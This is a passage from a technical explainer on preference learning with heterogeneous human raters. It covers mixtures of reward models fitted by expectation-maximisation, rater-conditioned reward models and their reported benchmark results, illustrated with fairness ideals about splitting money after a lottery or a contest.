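A mixture of reward models has a separate reward function for each of several groups of raters, along with an estimate of each group's share. An algorithm can infer the groups from which choices tend to come from the same rater, so nobody has to sort the raters beforehand. The dataset should therefore contain several choices from each rater and record that they came from the same person. With only one anonymous comparison per rater, very different groups can produce the same data.

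If λₖ is the share of group k and rₖ its reward function, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k \lambda_k \,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(A)-r_k(B))}}$$

When there are only two answers, a mixture of reward models predicts an unknown rater's choice no better than a single reward model, since both can match any percentage of raters choosing each answer. A mixture is useful when a developer wants to know what each group prefers, or when a rater's earlier choices show which group they probably belong to.

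### Two choices from the same rater

The American mix of fairness ideals and a population of error-prone meritocrats can both lead 64.2 percent of raters to prefer the equal split after a lottery and 18.6 percent to prefer it after a contest of performance. If each rater judges only one version, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations.

Now suppose that every rater judges both versions and that the dataset links the two choices. If the meritocrats' mistakes are independent, the explanations predict different combinations:

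| One rater's choices | Three fixed ideals | Meritocrats who make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split in both versions | 18.6% | 11.9% |
| Equal split only after the lottery | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| Larger share in both versions | 35.8% | 29.1% |
| Equal split only after the contest | 0% | 6.7% |

If the three groups are real, 100 raters would usually be enough to show it. Their pairs of choices would typically be about 12,000 times more probable under the three fixed ideals than under independent mistakes. Real raters also make mistakes, and if each choice had a 10 percent chance of going against the rater's ideal, evidence this strong would require more than four times as many raters.

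Forced choices may also explain the disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in comparisons reflects lasting differences between people or views that a choice between two answers can't express. Some raters may find both divisions acceptable and pick one only because the form requires it. Letting raters mark a tie would help distinguish them from raters with a firm view.

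### The limits of anonymous comparisons

It can be impossible to identify the groups from anonymous data, even if no rater makes mistakes. If half the raters are egalitarians and half are libertarians, 50 percent prefer the equal split in each version. The same is true if half are meritocrats and the other half want equal shares only after a contest. These two populations have no group in common, but a dataset with one comparison per rater would look the same for both.

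*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with rankings of four answers. Half the raters rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only two or three of the answers, the data could equally have come from raters split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved a general limit of this kind. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings: a rater picks a favourite from all the answers, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. A mixture of k such groups over m answers is not identifiable if

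$$m \le 2k-1$$

Different sets of groups can predict exactly the same rankings, so even unlimited data can't always show which set is right. When raters rank only two answers, this problem affects any mixture of two or more groups. With three groups, even complete rankings of five answers are not always enough to identify the right set.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the danger with an earlier analysis that fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates. Another set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well. The theorem means that a good fit alone can't establish that the blocs are real, though it doesn't show that an alternative exists for this particular election.

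*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that anonymous pairs are enough to identify two Bradley-Terry groups if the raters compare at least five shared answers. There are exceptions, but parameters drawn at random would almost never hit one. A common summary of the earlier result, that nobody can identify a mixture of reward functions from binary preferences without further context, is therefore true when there are only two answers but too strong in general.

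This result offers only limited help with fairness ideals. It covers two groups, not three, and assumes the developer knows the exact percentage for every pair. It also requires raters to sometimes choose the option they score lower, as the Bradley-Terry formula allows. Even if a developer showed raters five divisions for each question, anonymous data would not link the groups across questions. Unless the reward functions connected the questions, the developer would not know whether the people who let a lottery winner keep the money were the same people who rewarded performance.

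Longer rankings provide more information because one person chooses all the positions in a ranking. For three groups, the positive theorem of Zhao and colleagues requires complete rankings of at least eight answers, again with rare exceptions. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking raters to judge among three answers, because pairs alone can be insufficient. A developer who already uses pairwise comparisons may find it simpler to keep an anonymous code for each rater and show everyone several related questions.

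### The cost of assuming a single rater

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show what can happen when a model doesn't account for different groups of raters. They call this annotator misspecification, meaning that the model makes a wrong assumption about how raters choose. In their example, one rater likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. Both compare pairs of coffees at random temperatures, but the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. A model that assumes a single rater learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

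The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues used two language models as simulated raters, one trained on short sentences and the other on long sentences. After training on about 33,000 of their comparisons, the policy wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either of those models did. When all the comparisons instead came from one simulated rater that favored both short and long sentences, the policy correctly learned to write both, so the earlier failure came from the wrong assumption about the raters.

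A 4 and 2 split after a lottery could be a compromise between egalitarians and libertarians that neither group considers fair. But some people, such as the moderates among the MBA students, do choose splits like this.

Dumoulin and colleagues also tried to separate the two raters without knowing who had made which choice. This worked in the coffee example but failed in the larger test with sentences. The groups may therefore be hard to find in practice, even where anonymous data is enough to identify them in principle.

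### Expectation-maximisation

Fitting a mixture involves a circular problem. To learn what meritocrats prefer, one needs to know which raters are meritocrats, but to recognise them, one needs to know what meritocrats prefer. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between the two tasks:

1. Give each group a rough reward function and a rough share.
2. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each group, given the choices they made.
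3. Refit each group's reward function to all the choices, weighting each rater by their probability of belonging to that group. Set the group's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results hardly change.

Let cᵢⱼ be the choice that rater i made in comparison j, and Pₖ(cᵢⱼ) its probability under group k's reward function. In step 2, the probability that rater i belongs to group k is

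$$w_{ik} = \frac{\lambda_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_l \lambda_l \prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

The product runs over all the choices by one rater, which is why the dataset has to link them.

Suppose that the group shares are the American ones and that every choice has a 10 percent chance of going against the rater's ideal. Under Bradley-Terry, this error rate corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. A rater chooses the equal split after the lottery and the larger share after the contest. Before considering these choices, the probability that the rater is a meritocrat is 0.456, and a meritocrat makes both choices with probability 0.9 × 0.9. An egalitarian or a libertarian would have to slip once, which gives 0.9 × 0.1. The probability that the rater is a meritocrat is therefore

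$$\frac{0.456 \times 0.81}{0.456 \times 0.81 + 0.186 \times 0.09 + 0.358 \times 0.09} = 0.88$$

The same calculation for every combination gives:

| One rater's choices | Share of raters | Egalitarian | Meritocrat | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split in both versions | 19.5% | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Equal split only after the lottery | 41.8% | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Larger share in both versions | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
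| Equal split only after the contest | 5.4% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

These probabilities become weights in step 3. Group k's new reward function minimises

$$-\sum_i w_{ik} \sum_j \log P_k(c_{ij})$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that it weights each rater by the probability that they belong to the group. Of 1,000 raters, about 418 would choose the equal split only after the lottery. In the next fit, those 418 would count as 369 raters for the meritocratic reward function, 32 for the libertarian one and 17 for the egalitarian one.

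The estimated share of raters in each group moves towards the right value even from a poor initial guess. Suppose the algorithm knows each ideal's preferences and the error rate, but starts by assuming that each group contains a third of the raters. Its estimate of the share of meritocrats rises from 33.3 percent to 39.7 percent after one round and 42.7 percent after two, and eventually reaches 45.6 percent.

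In practice, the algorithm also has to learn what each group prefers, which makes the starting point more important. If all the reward functions start identical, every rater's probabilities of belonging to each group equal the group shares, every group gets the same fit, and the groups never separate. Even if the reward functions start out different, EM can settle on a solution that small changes can't improve although a better one exists, so developers can run it several times from different starting points and keep the best fit.

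Learning the groups' preferences also requires more choices per rater. Two questions with two answers each provide three independent frequencies. These are just enough to estimate two group shares and one error rate if the ideals are fixed in advance, as in the mixture that Cappelen and colleagues fitted in 2007. If each group can have any probability of choosing either answer, there are eight unknowns instead of three. Each rater then has to answer at least four questions for there to be as many frequencies as unknowns, and even four may not be enough. A reward model needs fewer choices per rater if it can apply what it learns about one question to similar ones.

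More choices also make it easier to place each rater. If someone answers two questions about lotteries and two about contests, always as a meritocrat would, the probability that they are a meritocrat rises from 0.88 in the example to 0.99. But if raters go against their ideal 30 percent of the time, the probability after two meritocratic choices is only 0.66. The retests of American spectators suggest that real people's error rates could be high.

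### MaxMin-RLHF: simulated raters in two groups

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues used a simpler version of EM with hard assignment, which puts each rater entirely in the group whose reward function makes their choices most probable. In the example above, everyone who chose the equal split only after the lottery would count fully as a meritocrat. The estimated share of meritocrats would be 41.8 percent instead of the true 45.6, because the algorithm would put every meritocrat who made one mistaken choice into another group. With many choices per rater, this error should be small.

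A 2024 test of the method used Tulu2-7B, an open language model. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following instructions about what kind of answer to prefer. In one dataset, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The other datasets contrasted concise with informative answers, and friendly with unfriendly ones. Each dataset had 60 raters for training, 30 from each group. After four rounds, the algorithm had put every rater in the correct group.

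A single reward model was poor at predicting the choices of small groups. In the dataset about difficulty, when the two groups were the same size, it predicted 66.8 percent of one group's choices and 70.4 percent of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the model's accuracy was 71.6 percent for the majority and 42.0 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a policy using both reward functions, always improving it for whichever group had the lower average reward. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of the original Tulu model on 50 prompts. In all three datasets, the policy's win rate under the minority's preferences was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data.

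This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the mixture because the mixture had learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. Its advantage over a single reward model also trained on equal groups was only 1 to 8 points, and with 50 prompts some of that could be chance. The groups were also unusually easy to find, because the simulated raters consistently followed opposite instructions about style. In the smaller experiment with film reviews, where 80 percent of the data came from the group that wanted positive reviews, the max-min policy learned to write reviews that were both positive and short.

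### MiCRo: weights that depend on the prompt

In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) let each group's weight depend on the prompt. They kept an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model fixed and added several small output layers, called heads, each of which scores answers differently. Another small network, the router, uses the prompt to set each head's weight. They trained the heads and the router together to predict the choices, with a penalty to discourage putting all the weight on one head.

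In Shen and colleagues' data, the "groups" were qualities of an answer, not groups of people. They used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, which contain pairs of answers with separate ratings for qualities such as verbosity, clarity and humour. For each quality, they turned the ratings into a comparison, so an answer could win on one quality and lose on another. They removed pairs in which the same answer won on every quality, then mixed the rest. This left about 23,500 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which they used to train five heads, and 5,800 from RPR, which they used to train ten.

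The heads learned different standards. On RPR, one head picked the clearer answer every time but the more creative one only 33 percent of the time. Another picked the more creative answer 90 percent of the time and the clearer one only 28 percent. Using the best head for each quality gave an average accuracy of 92.1 percent on RPR and 81.1 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9 and 76.3 percent for a single reward model. The best-head accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the heads using the test data.

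To choose between the heads in a realistic way, Shen and colleagues added a description of the desired quality to each prompt and retrained the router on 50 examples per quality. The router gradually shifted weight to the heads that predicted those examples well. The average accuracies were:

| | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
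| Shen and colleagues, with the retrained router | 78.3% | 82.2% |

A larger model trained on more than 500,000 detailed labels reached 84.0 percent on RPR but only 71.1 percent on HelpSteer2. The method helped less when the training data differed from the test data. With heads trained on 700,000 comparisons from many sources, it scored 81.1 percent on RPR, while a single reward model trained on the same data scored 80.0 percent.

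Prompt-dependent weights suit cases where different prompts call for different qualities, but they are less suitable for fairness ideals because a rater's ideal does not change with the prompt. If the choices were anonymous, two heads could fit both questions about the workers, one always favouring the equal split and the other always favouring the larger share. The router could give the equal-split head 64.2 percent of the weight after a lottery and 18.6 percent after a contest. The model would then match the percentages but have no head for meritocrats, the largest group of raters. Linking each rater's choices and using one set of weights for both versions would avoid this.

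### Tests of newer mixtures in 2026

Li and colleagues tested how much mixtures depend on the length of the rankings. In a synthetic experiment, they trained a small language model on rankings from two, three or four groups. With three or four groups, the model identified the groups no better than random guessing when trained on pairwise comparisons, but it recovered them when trained on longer rankings.

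They then compared several methods on two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Persona. In UltraFeedback, the groups are four criteria for judging an answer, such as honesty and helpfulness. Persona has pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles. The table includes EM-DPO, a method by Chidambaram and colleagues that combines EM with direct preference optimisation.

| Method | Correct group, UltraFeedback | Correct group, Persona | Correct prediction, UltraFeedback | Correct prediction, Persona |
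|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (DPO) | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

On UltraFeedback, the older mixtures found the right group barely more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On Persona, they predicted choices less accurately than a single model. The algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF had sorted that paper's own simulated raters perfectly. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues had the methods identify the group behind each ranking separately, without linking rankings from the same source.

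Their own method lengthens each ranking by having a language model write additional answers and placing them all below the ones that raters ranked. This raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 70.7 to 75.0 percent. But the additional answers contain no new human judgements, and the method assumes that every group would rank them last. That may be reasonable for poor answers, but not for a question about fairness, where a new answer might express a minority's ideal.

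A mixture can be more valuable when there are more raters. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a reward model made of several specialised parts. The model's score hardly changed as the number of raters grew from 10 to 100. A model with a single shared part did about as well with 10 raters but much worse with 100, when the raters disagreed more.

### How many groups?

The developer has to choose the number of groups. Adding a group almost always improves the fit to the training data, so a better test is whether it improves predictions of choices left out of training. Shen and colleagues found that too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads did little harm because the router gave them low weights. Having many heads made the router harder to train, though, and they suggest merging heads that make nearly the same predictions. On Persona, Li and colleagues found no significant benefit from using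 more groups than the 12 in the data.

A mixture of reward models can treat a small group's preferences as rater error. Suppose 3 percent of raters want equal shares only after a contest, and everyone goes against their ideal 10 percent of the time. A mixture of the three standard ideals can fit both questions perfectly without this group by estimating an error rate of 14.5 percent. The group can be detected only if its members answer more questions, because they keep making the same unusual choice, whereas ordinary errors seldom repeat.

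Using EM doesn't establish that raters disagree because they belong to groups with different values. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar procedure to estimate a single true preference for each comparison and how often each rater departs from those preferences. Like the method of Liu and colleagues, it could therefore treat a minority's fairness ideal as unreliability.

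### Groups that reflect style

The algorithm forms whichever groups best explain the choices, and these may have nothing to do with fairness. Suppose each rater makes 100 comparisons, only two of them about fairness. Half the raters choose the longer answer 70 percent of the time, and the other half choose the shorter answer just as often. Knowing a rater's preferred length improves the log likelihood of their other 98 choices by about 8, while knowing their fairness ideal improves the log likelihood of the two fairness choices by at most 1.1. A mixture with only two or three groups would therefore probably sort raters by preferred length.

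Differences in how people use a rating scale can also create misleading groups. *PEBS* (2026) points out that raters use a 0–100 scale differently, so a pooled model fits an average rater who may not resemble anyone. A mixture fitted to such ratings might separate generous raters from strict ones even if they rank the answers identically. Comparisons avoid this problem because they record only which answer a rater prefers.

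To find fairness ideals, a developer could fit the mixture only to questions about fair division and make the competing answers similar in length and tone. The developer could then test the groups on new questions by changing only the cause of the inequality from luck to performance. The meritocratic group should change its preference, and the other two should not.

### Raters who fit no group

The probabilities for each rater always add up to one, so a mixture assigns everyone to the available groups, however badly they fit. In the example, someone who wants equal shares only after a contest is classed as a libertarian with probability 0.60, although a libertarian would choose equal shares in either version only by mistake. A developer can flag raters whose choices are improbable under every group, or add a group that chooses at random to collect inconsistent raters. Both approaches need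 more than two choices per rater, since a single mistake can produce any combination in the table.

Raters can also seem to fit a group because the questions are too coarse. A moderate who wants 4 and 2 after a lottery and 6 and 0 after a contest would prefer the larger-share answer both times. The algorithm would give this person a 0.87 probability of being a libertarian and predict that they want the lottery winner to keep everything. Asking raters to compare 4 and 2 with 6 and 0 after a lottery would separate moderates from libertarians, and the mixture could then include a fourth group for moderates.

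## How does a reward model conditioned on the rater work?

A conditional reward model scores an answer using information about the rater as well as the prompt. It can give an equal split a high score for an egalitarian and a low one for a libertarian. To score answers for someone who rated nothing during training, a developer first asks them to compare a few answers.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains what a developer can gain from conditioning a reward model on the rater. If 64.2 percent of users prefer the equal split after a lottery, an assistant that always recommends it gives 64.2 percent of users the answer they prefer. If the assistant instead recommends each answer as often as users prefer it, only 54 percent get their preferred answer. An assistant that knew each user's ideal could give all of them the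 answer they prefer.

Researchers have mainly tried three approaches:

| Approach | Trained once, on many raters | Estimated for each rater | Comparisons from each rater in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Features that describe answers | A weight for each feature | 1 to 90 |
| Hidden variable | An encoder that summarises comparisons, and a reward model that uses the summary | A probability distribution over the hidden variable | 2 to 8 |
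| In-context | A transformer that reads examples along with the question | Nothing, since the model rereads the examples each time | 4 to 16 |

### Shared features and personal weights

In a reward-feature model, every rater shares the same features but gives them different weights. The reward of answer y to prompt x for rater h is

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_k w_{hk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here φₖ is the answer's score on feature k, and wₕₖ is how much the rater values that feature.

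Two features are enough for the question about the 6 dollars. The equality feature is 1 for the equal split and 0 for the larger share. The performance feature is 1 if the answer gives more to the more productive worker, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the equal split minus the reward for the larger share is the equality weight after a lottery, and the equality weight minus the performance weight after a contest.

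| Ideal | Equality weight | Performance weight | Gap after a lottery | Gap after a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Meritocratic | 2 | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Libertarian | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 means that the rater follows their ideal 88 percent of the time.

The performance feature has to depend on the cause of the inequality given in the prompt, because the same recommendation rewards performance when the inequality comes from performance but not when it comes from a lottery. The model also has to give the libertarian a negative weight on equality. With a weight of zero, it would score the two answers equally for them after a lottery.

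*LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) independently proposed the same formula, but LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so it would need a separate feature for leaving the money alone. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with 60 simulated users who often had opposite preferences. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51 percent of choices correctly, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89 percent. LoRe also reached 89 percent with a second feature.

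The model also needs an additional feature to represent moderates, who prefer 4-2. If the equality score falls steadily from 3-3 to 4-2 to 6-0, a positive weight on it ranks 3-3 first and a negative weight ranks 6-0 first, but no weight ranks 4-2 first. If the features include the winner's amount s and its square, the model can use the score 8s − s², which is 15 for 3-3, 16 for 4-2 and 12 for 6-0, and so ranks 4-2 first.

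### How well the features work for new raters

Barreto and colleagues learn the features and the training raters' weights together from comparisons labelled with an anonymous code for each rater. For a new rater, they keep the features fixed and estimate only the weights. This step is ordinary logistic regression, so it can't get stuck in a poor solution the way expectation-maximisation can.

The method was tested on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of answers, with a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. The raters were simulated, and each one liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model learned 32 features of its own from 60 raters and was then adapted to 500 new ones.

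| Comparisons from a new rater | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward model for everyone was right 62.6 percent of the time, more often than a model adapted to a new rater using five or fewer comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues likewise found that fitting personal weights to five comparisons from a real rater lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A developer could avoid this by starting from average weights and changing them slowly.

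The features have to be learned from data that distinguishes the raters. Barreto and colleagues trained a model on pooled comparisons and then adapted only its last layer to each new rater. With ten comparisons from that rater, its accuracy was 62.9 percent, hardly better than the single model's. A model that learned only what the average rater likes may have discarded the information that separates a libertarian from an egalitarian.

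They also proved a result about how many raters are needed. Suppose m raters each judge n comparisons, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on these data differs from the average loss in the whole population by at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

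V_within is how much the loss varies across one rater's comparisons, and V_between is how much the average loss varies across raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the effect of V_within, while more raters shrink the whole bound. If V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01, then 6,000 comparisons give a bound of 0.062 at 95 percent confidence when they come from 60 raters, and 0.015 when they come from 600.

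Taken literally, the formula favours 6,000 raters who each make one comparison, but the bound doesn't show whether the data are enough to learn any rater's weights. A sensible compromise is to have many raters each answer several related questions.

A developer can use the reward model to choose among several answers from a language model, picking the one that scores highest under the user's weights. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 answers per prompt. The more answers there were, the more often the simulated users preferred the adapted model's pick to the single model's.

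In a further test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters. These models reflect the average preferences of groups of people rather than those of individuals. The researchers removed the pairs on which nearly all the raters agreed. After 50 comparisons, the adapted model matched or beat the single model in most cases.

Some published results for this approach are unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so a model could recognise the rejected answer by its brackets and quotation marks. Correcting the formatting reduced accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

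### Inferring a hidden variable

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced an approach that doesn't require fitting weights for each new rater. An encoder reads a rater's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that describes the rater. The reward model then uses z along with the prompt and the answer. If Dₕ is the set of comparisons from rater h, training maximises

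$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards a z that helps predict the rater's choices. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from a standard distribution p(z), which represents a rater about whom the model has no data. This β is separate from the one in policy training.

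Poddar and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with simulated raters who each judged answers by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. They inferred each rater's z from two to eight of that rater's comparisons. With two types of rater, accuracy was 49.8 percent for a single reward model and 74.8 percent for the conditioned one. With four types, it was 53.5 and 61.5 percent. The single model's accuracy was low partly because the researchers had removed the comparisons on which all types agreed.

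Rewards for different values of z can have very different scales, which makes it harder to train one policy for all raters. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the raw reward with the average probability that the rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. This average is a Borda count computed separately for each rater, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

The encoder can fail by giving every rater the same distribution, as Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty is then zero, and the reward model predicts choices from the text alone, so it is effectively a single reward model for all raters. In their experiments with four types of rater, this happened at every penalty strength tested. Accuracy was 57.1 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for an ordinary reward model.

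They diagnosed the problem by reversing all of a rater's choices. A working encoder should give the reversed rater a very different z, but the collapsed one gave almost the same z. They then trained the encoder to flip the sign of z's average when the choices are reversed, which raised accuracy to 62.2 percent. This suits two of the ideals well, because a libertarian's choices are the reverse of an egalitarian's. But reversing a meritocrat's choices gives a rater who wants equal shares only after a contest, a view few spectators seem to hold.

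A developer can run a similar check by assigning each user someone else's profile. *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, a 2026 paper on recommendation data, reports that this hardly changed which answers several personalised models selected.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines a hidden variable with shared features. An encoder places the rater in a space of common preference patterns, and the rater's distance from each pattern determines the feature weights. The method's advantage over the next best method was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, when a new rater had given only one comparison. The weights must again be non-negative and add up to one, so a libertarian would need a pattern of their own.

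### Reading a rater's choices as examples

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to read several of a person's choices and predict the next one. Nothing in the model changes for a new person. In the simplified version that they analysed mathematically, the predicted probability of choosing one option over the other is

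$$\sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\tilde\phi_l\Big)^{\!\top} U\,\tilde\phi_q\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, φ̃ₗ is the difference in features between the two options in example l, and φ̃_q is the same difference for the new question. The label zₗ is +1 or −1, depending on which option the person chose. The model learns the matrix U once, from many people's data.

Sun and colleagues proved that this version can predict the wrong probabilities for some people no matter how many examples it is given, because the average label doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a reward gap of 1 between two options picks the better one 73 percent of the time, so their labels (+1 for the better option, −1 for the other) average 0.46. With a gap of 4, they pick it 98 percent of the time and the average is 0.96. The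 gap is four times as large but the average only about doubles, and one fixed matrix can't correct this for everyone.

One solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the reward gap equals half the average label divided by the average response time. For gaps of 1 and 4, the average times are 0.23 and 0.12 in the model's units, and the formula recovers both gaps.

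In a test of this approach, 42 people chose between pairs of foods. The table shows the model's accuracy for people whose choices were not in the training data.

| Examples | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The theorem applies to a simplified transformer, so it doesn't show that comparisons alone are never enough. Logistic regression can estimate a person's weights from the same kind of choices if the features are known. The food experiment treated several new people as one type, which assumes that a developer already knows who belongs together. Response times may be less useful for text, where they also depend on the length of the answers and the person's reading speed.

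Putting examples of a rater's choices into a chatbot's prompt may not work either. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices from each simulated rater, and the models' predictions were no better than chance. The models apparently ignored the examples and relied on their own judgement. Both date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

### When no comparison involves luck or merit

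A rater can make many comparisons without revealing their fairness ideal. If 2 percent of the questions are about fair division, someone who answers 10 random questions has an 18 percent chance of seeing even one. With 30 questions, the chance is 45 percent. The problem would be hard to notice from the model's overall accuracy, because getting every fairness question wrong would lower it by only two percentage points.

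What the model then predicts depends on the approach:

- **Reward features:** Both answers in every comparison have the same equality and performance scores, so any weights on these features fit equally well. If training penalises large weights, they end up at zero and the model is indifferent. Eldagla and colleagues instead penalise deviations from the population's weights, so the rater gets the average view.
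- **Hidden variable:** The model should fall back on the pooled prediction. When Poddar and colleagues flipped half of each rater's answers at random, so that the answers carried no information, accuracy was the same as for a single reward model.
- **In-context:** In the simplified transformer, examples that contain nothing related to fairness give a prediction of 50 percent. A full transformer could learn to predict the population average instead.

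The model may also infer a rater's fairness ideal from an unrelated preference. Suppose that 60 percent of libertarian raters and 40 percent of others prefer short answers. Learning that an American rater prefers short answers then raises the probability that they are libertarian from 36 to 46 percent. This inference is correct for the group, but most American raters who prefer short answers are still not libertarians.

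Methods that get more out of a few comparisons can't fully solve this. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups similar users so that it can draw on their preferences for a new user, and *PerSPL* (2026) has the model label additional pairs of answers for each user. If the user's own choices don't involve fairness, both methods have to rely on similarities in other preferences.

A better solution is to ask the rater questions. Poddar and colleagues choose the ones they expect to reveal the most about z, which gave the same performance with half as many questions in simulated robot tasks. For fairness ideals, the best first question depends on the population. If raters never make mistakes, the lottery question provides 0.94 bits of information about an American's ideal and the contest question provides 0.69, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. For Norwegians, the lottery question provides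 0.61 bits and the contest question 0.96, so the contest question should come first.

### Conditioning on country or politics

A developer could instead give the model the rater's country or political views. This requires no comparisons from a new rater, but it doesn't help much in predicting an individual's answers. In an equal mix of American and Norwegian raters with the proportions used earlier, country explains about 6 percent of the variance in answers to the lottery question and 5 percent for the contest question. The meritocratic ideal is the most common in both countries, so knowing a rater's country wouldn't change the best guess of their ideal. Country would matter more between Norway and China, where the majorities may prefer different answers after a lottery.

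A rater's politics probably predicts their fairness ideal poorly too. American conservatives and other Americans differed by only 0.11 in the average Gini coefficient they chose. A reward model conditioned only on politics would predict the same preferences for every conservative, so it would still average over the differences among them, as a single reward model does for all raters.

Group information is more useful as a starting point that a person's own choices can override. Suppose raters go against their ideal 10 percent of the time, and someone rejects the equal split after a lottery. The probability that they are libertarian is 83 percent if they are American and 61 percent if they are Norwegian. If they choose the larger share in two lottery questions and two contest questions, the probabilities rise to 98 and 96 percent, so the country hardly matters.

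### How long a stored profile stays accurate

Raters' inconsistency limits how well a profile can predict their choices. If a rater goes against their ideal 30 percent of the time, even a model that represents the ideal perfectly will predict only 70 percent of their choices. The modest retest correlations suggest that such inconsistency may be common. Poddar and colleagues found that their method still outperformed a single reward model when they flipped a quarter of the answers used to infer z, and that more comparisons helped.

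A model's stated uncertainty may not reflect this noise. Lee and colleagues calculate a separate variance σᵢ² for each comparison and combine them as

$$\sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

The formula doesn't account for whether the comparisons agree, so two contradictory choices can make the model as confident as two consistent ones.

People's views can also change, for example after losing a job, and a profile that averages out noise will be slow to reflect the change. Suppose a rater gives four meritocratic answers, two about lotteries and two about contests, and then becomes a libertarian. With the American shares of each fairness ideal and a 10 percent error rate, the model's estimated probability that the rater is a meritocrat is still 92 percent after they reject the equal split in one new lottery question. It falls to 56 percent after a second such answer and 12 percent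 after a third. Giving recent answers more weight would help the model adapt faster, but it would also treat more errors as changes of mind.

Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. An in-context model is easier to update because a developer can remove old examples without retraining, but someone still has to decide which examples are out of date. A developer could ask raters the same few questions every few months, stating the cause of the inequality each time so that a change in a rater's beliefs about the cause isn't mistaken for a change in their fairness ideal.

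## How do single, mixture and conditional models compare on real raters?

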